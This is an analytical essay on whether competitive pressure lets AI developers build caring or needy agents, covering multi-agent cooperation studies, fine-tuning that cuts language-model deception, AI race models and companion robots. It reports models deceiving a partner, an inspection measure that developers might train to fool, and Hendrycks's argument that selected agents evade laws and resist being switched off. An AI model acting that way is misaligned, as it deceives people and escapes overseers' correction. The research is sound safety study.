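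*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, October 2026) describes an agent that reciprocates cooperation and defection without seeing its partner's rewards. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its possible actions. It then estimates how good the result would be for itself and how good it would seem from the partner's position. It adds the partner's estimated value to its own to cooperate, or subtracts it to defect. The agent tracks how cooperative the partner has been and switches between the two accordingly.

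Morri and colleagues report that a single reciprocating agent can bring ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. This is the most encouraging result for a company that wants to adopt a social motive before its rivals, because the motive can help even in a selfish market. But the researchers tested only pairs, and they acknowledge that reciprocity is clearest there, since each player knows who defected. In a market of fifty companies, punishing one cheat may hurt several honest firms. Their agent also punishes by trying to make its partner worse off, another feature Byrnes would leave out. A developer could give an agent a rule for withdrawing cooperation without giving it a motive to harm, though the threat might then be weaker.

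Experiments with larger populations give mixed results. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares altruistic, selfish and mixed populations that share a resource. When the agents followed simple rules, altruistic populations did best in harsh conditions and mixed populations did best in rich ones. When the agents were language models, each prompted to be altruistic or selfish, mixed populations were no longer consistently the best. Smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish, and altruistic ones sometimes harvested too little and starved.

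Selfish motives can also hurt the agents that have them. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), researchers prompted some language-model agents to care about their own survival and reproduction and others to be moral. The selfish agents treated others of their own type as dangerous competitors. In one case, an agent attacked another selfish agent unprovoked and cut its health from 20 points to 14. As a result, the selfish agents were outnumbered in every fight. A company whose agents sabotaged each other would have a similar disadvantage, though it could probably fix this by telling them to cooperate among themselves and compete with everyone else.

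### Training a model to treat others like itself

Self-other overlap fine-tuning changes how a language model processes information about others, rather than adding a reward for helping. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from research on empathy, which suggests that the brain partly represents other people's experiences as it represents its own.

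The researchers used a scenario in which the model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Bob asks the model which room to search, and the model counts as deceptive if it sends him to the cheap object instead. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was recommending a room to itself or to Bob, then trained the model to reduce the difference between its internal activations on the two prompts at one layer. A model would not normally mislead itself, so processing the two cases more similarly should make its answers to Bob honest too.

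The table shows the share of deceptive answers and the score on MT-Bench, a general test of a model's answers, before and after training.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | After | MT-Bench before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

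Simply asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. Training all three models, with five runs each, took only about 65 minutes on one graphics processor. The smallest model had no measured loss of general ability, while the two larger models, which are closer to what companies sell, lost about 5 per cent. A loss of that size could matter to a developer on a crowded leaderboard.

The size of the improvement depends on the test. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that deceptive answers from the same Mistral model fell from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent. In a new scenario about a treasure hunt, training eliminated deception in the two larger models, but Mistral still gave deceptive answers 99.7 per cent of the time. The small model may have learned something specific to scenarios with burglars and rooms rather than general honesty.

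MT-Bench also doesn't measure the disadvantage that matters most here. The scenario gives the model the goal of keeping the expensive object from Bob, but the trained model nearly always tells him where it is. A buying agent with the same habit might reveal its spending limit to a supplier. If it could pay up to 100 and the supplier would accept 70, it might settle at 85 by keeping its limit secret, but pay nearly 100 by revealing it. An agent could avoid this without lying by declining to answer, but the prompts asked for one room or the other. A fairer test would let the model decline and count how often it revealed something its owner wanted to protect.

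Carauleanu and colleagues checked that the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, the two smaller models always correctly identified where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95.2 per cent of the time.

They also applied the method to a simple game in which one agent earned a reward for luring another into a trap. After training, the rewarded agent behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the reward for trapping stayed in place. But the researchers applied the overlap training throughout, and didn't test what happens when it stops and the reward continues. Byrnes expects an agent to unlearn kind habits in that situation.

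In the same game, honest agents had more overlap between "self" and "other" than deceptive ones, and this measure always distinguished the two when each test used more than 500 games. Inspectors could use it if they had access to the agent's internal activations, though a developer might learn to train for a good score without making the agent honest. It is still a more direct check than asking a company what weights it put in its reward function.

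### How far these motives are from human ones

The social motives in these games are much simpler than the drives Byrnes describes. The benevolent, guilty and envious agents respond to how many apples the others have, while Byrnes's Sympathy Reward depends on how another person feels. None of the games has an equivalent of his Approval Reward, because no agent's reward depends on what the others think of it. The agents also can't come to see one another as friends or enemies.

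*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) tries to make an agent's guilt term more humanlike by fitting it to human data, and arrives at a weight of 1.118 on the guilt an agent feels when its partner's payoff falls short. In the task, two agents take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one for 20 rounds, and each observes only four numbers. A weight fitted to that choice is probably a poor guide to how guilty an agent should feel about misleading a customer.

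Agents with social motives need a way to tell how others are doing. Hughes and colleagues and Wang and colleagues let agents see each other's rewards, which a competitor would not allow. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn to predict its own rewards, then use those predictions to estimate others' rewards from what it saw them do. This worked well when all the agents valued the same things. When two of the five valued apples twice as highly, the agents still cooperated, but no group learned to give those two more apples. When the agents could see only part of the map, the most successful inequity-averse design failed because its forecasts of how well others would do were misleading. A robot judging the feelings of a frightened customer would face both differing values and limited information.

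Cooperative behaviour doesn't require a kind motive either. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that earn extra reward when their actions change what other agents do. In one test, an agent could eat apples or open a box in which another agent was trapped. An ordinary learner never opened the box, but an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of games. In the game Harvest, groups with one version of the influence reward earned a collective reward of 1,073, against 750 for groups with inequity aversion. In Clean Up, another version earned 392, against 275. A developer who wants cooperative agents could therefore choose this motive over guilt or benevolence and get better results. But the influence reward gave the agent that opened the box no reason to care about its partner's welfare, and the same motive could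 equally well reward manipulation.

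## Models and tests of what competition does to restraint

In Wang and colleagues' simulations, kind motives tended to disappear when the researchers judged each agent by its own earnings. AI companies face similar pressure, but they can also watch their rivals, decide how careful to be and make agreements. Several researchers have modelled races between developers to work out how careful developers remain when care slows them down.

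### How much care a leader can afford

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

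Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader 0.1 ahead and enmity at 0.5. If both take complete precautions, the leader wins and gets 1, and the rival gets 0.5. But the rival can win by cutting its precautions to just under 0.9, which raises its expected payoff to almost 0.9. The leader can regain first place with a small cut of its own, and then the rival can cut again. The cuts end when the rival no longer gains by winning. If the leader's precautions are at s, the rival has to go below s − 0.1 to win, so winning is worth at most s − 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × s. The two are equal when s is 0.2. In general,

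s = lead / enmity

as long as that comes to less than 1. Otherwise the leader takes complete precautions. In the example, the leader wins with an AI that has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Its expected payoff is 0.2 and the rival's is 0.1, so both do much worse than they would have done with complete precautions.

A developer considering bodily needs or social drives can treat s as the capability that the design uses up. With a lead of 0.1, it could adopt a design that uses up 0.2, because a rival that undercut it would run an even greater risk of disaster. If the design uses up 0.3, the rival can win with precautions just under 0.2. Winning that way is worth almost 0.2 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.15. The leader would then get about 0.1, half of what it would get with a design that used up 0.2.

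Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety requires giving up one unit of capability. If a better design halved that loss, the leader could still give up only 0.2 of its capability, but it would get safety of 0.4. This supports Byrnes over Holtman, since in this model reducing the capability lost to safety leads to more safety without any enforcement.

The leader can give up performance equal to twice its lead only if the rival believes it would endanger itself by leaving out the design. A company whose robots ignore a fallen pedestrian may face bad publicity, but it probably won't expect a disaster that ruins everyone. Against such a rival, the leader can adopt only a design that lowers performance by less than its lead. In the model, a team can also choose any level of safety, whereas a design may do nothing below a certain strength, as Byrnes thinks is true of sympathy. If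 the weakest useful version lowers performance by 0.3 and the leader can give up only 0.2, it may well leave the drive out.

The chance of disaster also depends on how many teams are racing and what they know. The formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
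|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The range from 0 to 1 is arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter. More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in each column. The risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. AI companies publish benchmark scores, so they are probably closer to the last column than to the first. Halving the capability a team gives up for safety reduces the risk here too. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and all capabilities known, it cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent.

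### Restraint that rivals can see

Teams in this model choose their precautions only once, so they can't stop when they see a rival stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology over time and choose when to stop. Progress raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but it also raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have already built.

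Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 2 per cent if its rival made no progress, but would also carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The firm will continue whatever its rival does. Later the gain falls to 1 per cent and the risk rises to 2 per cent. The firm now wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too. If the rival continues, the danger remains, and stopping would only lose the firm customers.

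If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the time the gain from further progress has fallen to the level of the risk. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will notice and, as the only firm still advancing, will find further progress not worth the danger. Competing firms still go further than a monopolist would, because improvements are worth more to a firm with a close rival.

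The agreement to stop is fragile. If each firm takes a long time to detect that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and a disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival of being a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and when it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects of the other. Somewhat faster detection can make things worse at moderate trust, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Very fast detection solves this problem.

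Information was dangerous in the earlier model because a team that knows how close its rival is has a reason to cut corners. It mostly helps in this model because a team that can see its rival holding back is freer to hold back too. This makes Holtman's point about inspection more important for the two designs, since a company that suspected its competitors of secretly lowering the weight on sympathy would have less reason to keep its own weight up. But the comparison favors both designs, because a firm that stops in this model can't start again, whereas a company that adopted social drives could remove them in its next update.

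People often describe the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it increases several risks, its rewards may be smaller than they look, and it makes opponents more likely to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can face a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is low, and they face a coordination problem when it is high. Developers of a machine that could cause a catastrophe would probably face the coordination problem. A purchasing agent that ignores suppliers' distress endangers its owner very little, so sellers of ordinary products are more likely to stay in a prisoner's dilemma, and appeals to their own safety won't persuade them to add sympathy.

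Real people may also drop restraint before they have lost anything by it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it added to a risk that fell only on the person who chose it. This risk was capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and the competition was otherwise the same. The researchers concluded that people's attitudes to risk didn't fully explain unsafe choices, and that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. Unlike participants in a simplified game, company boards have lawyers and shareholders, and they have more time to think. But if boards react similarly, a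 rival's announcement of a faster robot could lead a company to remove its robots' needs before it has lost any customers.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe developers pay a cost that unsafe ones avoid and also progress more slowly. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, they finish a six-step race in four rounds, while safe developers need six. Bodily needs would mostly add costs, which a rich company could pay, but social drives would mostly take time, which money can't easily make up for.

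### A cost that changes as AI improves

The cost of a safe design will probably change as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) measures capability and safety by the total amount developers have spent on each. If a company has spent $10 billion on capability and needs $1 billion of safety work to keep the result safe, its safety tax is 10 per cent. Some dangers have a lasting solution, such as fire-resistant materials that builders can also use in much larger buildings at little extra cost. Other dangers are more like those in computer security, where each advance gives attackers new openings. Many technologies have problems of both kinds.

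Cotton-Barratt expects the tax usually to start low, rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. A weak technology needs little protection. In a mature one, people have already found the best safety methods and only have to apply them. In between, they also have to do the research. He guesses the height of the peak matters most for whether competitors can coordinate to accept the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the tax stays afterwards. If the tax never goes above 0.1 per cent, he thinks coordination should be fairly easy. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat more capable than people.

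A leader's advantage has to cover its largest performance loss, not just its average loss. A company with a 10 per cent lead might lose an average of 5 per cent over ten years and still fall behind in the one year when it loses 30 per cent. That resembles the bidding contests discussed earlier, where the average loss was small but a few losses were decisive.

Once expensive research had explained the circuit behind a social drive, other developers could copy it cheaply, but the part that reads people's feelings may need continual updating, as computer security does. A supplier's AI will get better at faking misery, so a buying agent will need better ways to detect it. A more capable robot may also find ways to make people look content without helping them, and the developer would have to readjust the weights for each new model. Cotton-Barratt notes that when capability arrives in large jumps,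 nearly all the extra work just after a jump may have to go into safety. That is also when a developer would most like to release the new model and start earning from it.

Bodily needs seem to involve less research but more permanent overhead. Man and colleagues' classifier, for example, would need extra computing every time someone trained a new one. The overhead could fall if developers found a way for the network to test its choices with less computing, but it would probably never reach zero as long as a robot had to recharge early and refuse some jobs.

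A forum post, *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, proposes using expensive, specialised agents only for the fewer than 1 per cent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If the safe agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one and handles 1 per cent of the work, average costs rise by 9 per cent, compared with 900 per cent if it handled all of it. This works well when somebody can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous. A hospital, for example, could keep a few cautious agents for handling viruses and use ordinary ones for laundry.

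Saving the expensive agents for high-stakes tasks works less well for compassion. Nobody knew that a man would fall near the underpass that evening, so the company would have sent its cheap robot. The company could program that robot to call a compassionate one whenever it saw an injured person, but then it would need to recognise injuries and stop, which is most of what the company wanted from the expensive one. In bargaining, sympathy costs the owner most in high-stakes tasks, so a company would be tempted to use its kind agents for everything else.

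### Breeding selfish agents

Race models describe developers who choose how careful to be. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that any one developer's choice may have little effect on the outcome. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He expects AI agents to meet these conditions because they will have different goals and abilities, developers will base new agents on old ones, and companies will copy the agents that do best. He therefore expects selfish agents to outcompete altruistic ones, even if some developers build the latter. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at other people's expense, whether or not it intends this.

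Hendrycks also explains why limits on behaviour are a handicap. An agent told "never break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time and still do better, because it can break the law when that helps it. Small advantages build up quickly. Suppose half of all agents have the weaker limit and companies copy them 5 per cent more often than the others at each new release. After 10 releases they make up 62 per cent of agents, and after 50 releases, 92 per cent. He adds that AI generations could eventually take minutes.

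Extra options help an agent only if it uses them well and others don't treat it differently for having them. A supplier who expects an agent to break one promise in five will give less in return for its promises. An agent that can't break promises might then earn more, but only if suppliers can tell the two apart. The less restricted agents could also lose their advantage in copying. If fines and lost customers reduced their copying by 6 per cent at each release, that would slightly outweigh their 5 per cent advantage, and they would slowly decline.

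Hendrycks proposes designing agents' intrinsic motivations carefully as one defence, and both designs would attempt this. But he also expects successful agents to develop self-preservation, since they can't achieve their goals if they stop working. Competition might therefore favour a bodily need that keeps a robot in working order, provided that the robot still does its job, but remove the link that makes the robot share its energy with a stranger. Owners who want to switch their robots off would also oppose the need for self-preservation. The approval drive is the only social drive that a rival would obviously want, and only if it makes agents obedient or pleasant.

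*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized Hendrycks for relying on verbal arguments where biology and economics have plenty of formal models. The criticism was fair, and his general prediction still needs a model that covers customers, regulators and the penalties for being caught. Wang and colleagues' experiments with evolving agents provide a partial test. The agents became selfish or cooperative depending on how the researchers grouped and judged them.

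Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection but say the same is true of dog breeding. Breeders removed aggressive dogs and kept obedient ones, which made many breeds meek. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, they can select for traits they like, and a competitive market needn't favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that agents which copied themselves without human control and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

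They point to technologies that grew safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and careless ones can lose customers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures that led to expensive settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. Regulation and better engineering helped in both cases.

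The comparison with airlines works best where the customer is also the person at risk. Passengers choose an airline knowing they will be on the plane. A company that buys a negotiating agent doesn't suffer when the agent bullies a supplier, and the man by the underpass isn't a customer of the delivery company. Rules and lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, and Boudry and Friederich include liability laws among the things that make competition safe. For the two designs, this suggests that the market might reward a robot that doesn't hurt its owner, but would need outside pressure, such as liability law, to reward one that is kind to strangers.

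Breeders don't always want gentle animals. Boudry and Friederich write that if an army selected the most lethal AI systems, those systems would still count as domesticated. They also accept that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, because it has many more uses, and that developers poorly understand its inner workings. Before genetics, crop breeders also had a poor understanding of how their plants worked, and their experiments sometimes produced poisonous ones.

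The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. Their paper *Evolvable AI* separates "breeder" scenarios, where people choose what survives, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object that his comparison with farm animals is misleading, because breeders choose superficial traits like fur colour, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which narrows the intelligence gap that lets people keep control. They add that a company may select for docile agents while the platforms and users who adapt those agents select for engagement or for getting around filters.

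Boudry replies that selection by many people with different preferences is still breeding. Thousands of independent owners bred dogs, and he argues that such variety makes it less likely that all agents will end up selfish. He accepts that an agent adapted to deceive people is harmful, but he attributes the harm to human intentions. He also notes that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

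He may be right about blind evolution, but the dispute matters less for whether developers would adopt either design. If customers prefer agents that don't stop for strangers, companies will remove the drive deliberately, with the same result as if evolution had removed it. The reply to Hendrycks therefore leaves open what buyers, users and regulators will choose.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) raises a problem with relying on breeders at all. People will have to judge complex agents by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. If an agent does something terrible once in 100,000 actions on average, a test of 10,000 actions will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The paper also argues that a trade-off between usefulness and control makes the danger worse. Agents with bodily needs or built-in social drives would face the same testing problem,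 since a drive that works in every demonstration could fail in a rare situation nobody tested. The paper argues that society should act on the worst outcomes experts consider possible. That is a reason for regulation, but it doesn't make either design more attractive to a company.

### Whether good behaviour can pay for itself

Selection could also favour kinder agents if customers like them. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies are in a race to the bottom that, surprisingly, leads to better alignment. Newer models score better on alignment tests, and pressure to release models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. If that is right, part of the alignment tax is negative, because a model that understands what people want and reliably does it is safer and easier to sell.

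The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Companies train their models with such tests in mind, so rising scores may partly reflect practice. Boudry also describes today's systems as obedient and helpful to the point of being sycophantic and annoyingly cautious. Customers seem to have rewarded obedience and helpfulness, but nothing in the comparison suggests that they would pay for an agent that stood up for somebody else against its owner, as a strong sympathy drive would sometimes make it do.

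Some theory rules out a negative tax. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that a language model represents features such as safety as directions in the space of its internal activity, and that its capabilities occupy a region of that space. The tax rate is the square of how far the safety direction extends into the capability region. It is zero when the two are at right angles, 25 per cent at 60 degrees and 50 per cent at 45 degrees. Because a square can't be negative, the best possible result in this theory is an improvement in safety with no loss of capability.

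That doesn't refute Rinehart, because Young's theory concerns the best trade-offs available to a developer, and most real models probably fall short of them. If a model misunderstands instructions, fixing that can make it both safer and more useful, and the developer will have to trade one against the other only later. That may be why Carauleanu and colleagues' training reduced general ability only in their two larger models, though three models from different families are too few to establish a trend. If the pattern held, evidence that today's products can be made safer without losing performance would be a poor guide to how much performance later ones would lose.

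The behaviour of commercial models is also an uncertain guide to agents with needs or social drives, because it consists of trained habits. Developers can adjust a habit case by case, for example by training a model to refuse questions about weapons but answer questions about chemistry homework. A need or drive works through the reward function and affects everything the agent learns, including for tasks where the developer doesn't want that effect. It may therefore reduce performance more than a habit that produces the same behaviour.

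Built-in drives should still last longer than habits, which Byrnes expects an agent to unlearn on the job. Someone would have to remove a drive on purpose, and an inspector or a court could trace that decision. But a company could easily remove a drive once it noticed that the drive hurt performance.

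## The commercial record: what companies have sold, withheld and said

Some customers already pay for machines that need looking after. Panasonic sells a home robot called Nicobo, a knitted ball about the size of a small cushion. It can't clean or move from place to place. It wags its tail, turns on the spot, picks up a few Japanese words over time and sometimes breaks wind. Owners can't control it, and it may ignore them when they speak. In Panasonic's *Why the World Needs “Weak” Robots Like NICOBO* (2023), the project leader, Yoichiro Masuda, says his team removed all its functions so that users would expect nothing from it.

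### The appeal of a helpless robot

The team began in 2017 with no experience of making robots. According to Panasonic's *NICOBO, a robot born out of empathy with consumers*, the team approached universities and companies for a partner and found Michio Okada, an engineering professor at Toyohashi University of Technology. Okada had spent over a decade on what he calls weak robots, which need people to finish a task. His Sociable Trash Box is a small bin on wheels that can detect litter but can't pick it up. It wanders around until somebody notices and puts the litter in the bin.

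Okada thinks machines that do everything unaided don't necessarily make their users happier, because the users don't feel involved or get better at anything. He says being responsible for something small and vulnerable can ease loneliness and give people a sense of competence. Panasonic (2021) described the robot as a "dependent companion", particularly for people who live alone.

Panasonic's Nicobo robot sold quickly at first, but to few customers. Its 2021 crowdfunding campaign reached its target in six and a half hours. The Luxe Review's *Panasonic Nicobo robot cat is too kawaii* (2021) reported a single run of 320 robots, all sold in advance at about £300 each plus a subscription. That is roughly £96,000 before subscriptions, a tiny sum for Panasonic, and a low target can be reached quickly. SoraNews24's *Panasonic develops a weak robot that farts* (2023) reported that general sales began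 in May 2023 at 60,500 yen, then about $448, with a monthly fee from 1,100 yen.

Masuda says the fee encourages customers to see the purchase as a commitment, like giving a dog a new home. Panasonic's *ベーシックプラン料金規約* (2026), the terms of the basic plan, makes the subscription a condition for the robot to work. An owner who cancels within 12 months pays a further 11,000 yen, under Panasonic's *NICOBO サービスプランの加入・解約に関する注意事項* (2026). At the 2023 prices, three years with a Nicobo cost at least 100,100 yen, and fees make up about 40 per cent of that. Nicobo therefore needs its owner's subscription, but this is a commercial requirement set by Panasonic, and presumably the robot can neither sense it nor do anything about it.

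Groove X, a Tokyo start-up, sells a far more expensive robot called Lovot. GROOVE X (2019) announced general sales from 31 August 2019. Tom's Hardware's *This Pricey Robot’s Only Job Is to Be Adorable* (2019) described a machine with large cartoon eyes, meant to do little besides roam the home and demand attention, and gave a planned American price of about $3,000. The special-colour models in GROOVE X's *LOVOT RUBY/AMBER Released as '2026 LIMITED COLOR COLLECTION'* (2026) cost 699,600 yen, more than eleven times the 2023 price of a Nicobo. With a monthly fee of at least 9,000 yen, owning one for three years costs over a million yen.

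The current Lovot has a powerful NVIDIA computer module, capable of up to 100 trillion operations a second, which it uses to remember each family member's face and respond to gestures. GROOVE X says it aims this technology at comfort instead of convenience, and at people's "innate desire to nurture and feel needed".

### How attached the owners are

Early Nicobo users told Panasonic that the robot comforted them and made them laugh, and some thought of it as a housemate, a pet or a member of the family. These users had paid in advance for an odd product, so they were probably the easiest customers to please.

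Groove X offers physiological evidence. In an observational study, Lovot owners had higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding, than non-owners. The study can't show that the robot caused the difference, since people who like nurturing things may be more likely to buy a Lovot. A joint study with the cosmetics company Shiseido found that 15 minutes of contact with a Lovot lowers cortisol, a hormone linked to stress. Lovot is also soft and warm, so to test whether its neediness contributes to these effects, researchers would have to compare it with something equally soft and warm that isn't needy.

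Retention is more convincing evidence, because owners have to keep paying. Groove X claims high retention, which it measures by the contracts still active more than 1,000 days after purchase. A few owners may keep paying for a robot they no longer use, but at 9,000 yen a month there can't be many. But the figure covers only people willing to spend several hundred thousand yen upfront.

Other home robots seem to lose their appeal. GROOVE X's *First time, another one, this time for sure* (2026) advertises a refund guarantee, benefits for buying a second Lovot, and a special offer for people who have stopped turning on another company's robot, which it describes as "sleeping in the corner of your room". GROOVE X presumably thinks there are a fair number of these owners, since it built a campaign around them. Panasonic anticipated the same problem and keeps sending Nicobo new words, new eyes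 and new farts so that customers don't get bored with a helpless robot that has little use beyond its charm.

### Care as the product and care as a cost

Buyers of household robots that do chores want machines that need less from their owners, unlike Nicobo. IDC (2025), a market research firm, counted 17.42 million smart vacuum cleaners shipped worldwide in the first three quarters of 2025, up 18.7 per cent on the year before. Customers valued better navigation, obstacle recognition and docks that empty the machine automatically, which removes one of the last jobs the owner had to do for it.

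The difference is whether the owner wants to spend time caring for the robot. Suppose a robot needs 15 minutes of attention a day. A Lovot owner bought the robot for this kind of attention and may wish it needed more. A delivery company with 200 such robots would need 50 hours of labor a day, or more than six full-time workers, without delivering any more parcels.

Attachment also changes what a robot is worth to its owner. In the earlier example, a robot that cost 100 to replace valued itself at 300 and refused jobs that its owner wanted done. Someone who loves a Lovot may well value it at 300 too, and would approve if it refused to go near the stairs to avoid a fall that would ruin it. A depot manager equally attached to a delivery robot would keep it running long after it made sense to buy a new one. A bodily need that makes a delivery robot unprofitable could therefore suit a companion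 robot very well, and companionship may be the first market in which anyone sells a homeostatic agent at a profit.

Competition probably puts less pressure on companies in this market as well. According to IDC, Chinese brands won the vacuum business through faster product cycles and aggressive pricing, while iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba, declined and was acquired. Buyers can compare vacuums on suction, battery life and price, but they can't easily compare companion robots on affection, and a family that has named its robot is unlikely to swap it for one that is 10 per cent cheaper. Colin Angle, who built iRobot around the Roomba, may have reached a similar conclusion. Crowe (2026), in *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots*, reports that his new company, Familiar Machines & Magic, came out of secrecy in May 2026 with a companion robot.

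Weakness might sometimes save money in logistics, too, if strangers help for free. A delivery robot stuck on a kerb could wait for a passer-by to lift it, as the Sociable Trash Box waits for people to pick up litter, and the company could then use a cheaper robot. But people might be less willing to help if 200 robots needed it on the same streets every day. Some people are also hostile to robots. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a review of how people empathise with robots and respond to robots that seem to empathise with them, opens with the destruction of HitchBOT, a cute hitchhiking robot that relied on strangers for rides. Many people were shocked, but their empathy didn't protect the robot.

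The success of Nicobo and Lovot is weak evidence for the bodily-needs design, because Man and Damasio want a machine whose own needs lead it to look after people, while Panasonic and Groove X sell robots whose apparent needs lead people to look after them. The appearance of need is enough for that and doesn't make the robot refuse anything, so a company that wants the sales has no reason to build a robot with real needs. Much the same is true of emotional displays. Tech Edition's *Why Intempus believes robots need human-like emotional states* describes a start-up whose 19-year-old founder, Teddy Warner, wants to make robots seem more human through the way they move and react. A worker might find it useful if a robot hesitated visibly before a risky lift, and the robot could do that whether or not it had anything to lose.

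### Feeling Machines and Softmax

Kingson Man, who has done the most to turn the bodily-needs design into working programs, has his own company. Yoshida and Man give his affiliation in 2025 as Feeling Machines LLC, in the United States. The firm doesn't appear to have a public website or anything for sale, and its visible output is research, such as the experiments with food-sharing agents and the code behind them. Man has apparently not yet found or looked for a customer. This isn't necessarily a commercial failure, because he may have set up the company only to do research.

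Softmax is larger and easier to follow. Emmett Shear, who founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, started it with engineer David Bloomin and Adam Goldstein, an entrepreneur who had later studied how cells signal to one another. It pursues what it calls organic alignment, the process by which individuals learn to form larger wholes, as cells form organisms and people form societies. In *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025), a podcast interview from the venture capital firm a16z, Shear argued that trying to control and steer AI is fatally flawed. He wants systems that care about people and can refuse harmful requests, and hopes to get them by training many agents together in simulations.

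Shear's approach doesn't quite match either design. His hope is closest to the view of Christov-Moore and colleagues, who expect mutually dependent agents to learn to care for one another. Yoshida and Man's agents didn't learn to do so without a built-in link. But Softmax uses far more varied agents and games, and might see cooperation that those small simulations were too simple to produce.

Most of what Softmax has released is software for running such games. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists six from the company, including mettagrid, a fast grid world for training many agents at once; cogames, a set of cooperative games; and coworld, which outside developers use to test and upload their own games.

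By November 2026 the company had turned these tools into a public service. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* invites people to enter their coding agents in leagues of multiplayer games, study the replays, improve the agents and climb the rankings. Users bring a model from another company, such as Claude or Codex, or train their own. Softmax argues that today's AI systems train on fixed, single-player problems, while the real world is social and keeps changing. It expects cooperation and negotiation learned in the games to carry over to real work.

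A ranked league could work against that aim by favouring selfish agents, as happened in Wang and colleagues' randomly mixed games, unless cooperation is the way to win or the organisers match cooperative players with each other. Softmax may have designed its games with this in mind. But it offers users the chance to "level up" their agents, so a user who finds that ruthlessness wins matches has an incentive to train for it.

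Softmax was still small and mainly a research group. *Who we are* lists Shear and Bloomin as founders and 21 other staff, while Goldstein is now a board member and "founder emeritus". Softmax calls itself an independent research lab supported by a small group of individuals and organisations. *Essays and research* includes two essays that Shear and Bloomin published in October 2026, one on where trust in AI comes from and the other on the main approaches to alignment. After more than a year and a half, Softmax offered a place to train and test agents but had not released a caring agent that a business could buy instead of an ordinary one.

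### What large developers paid for in 2026

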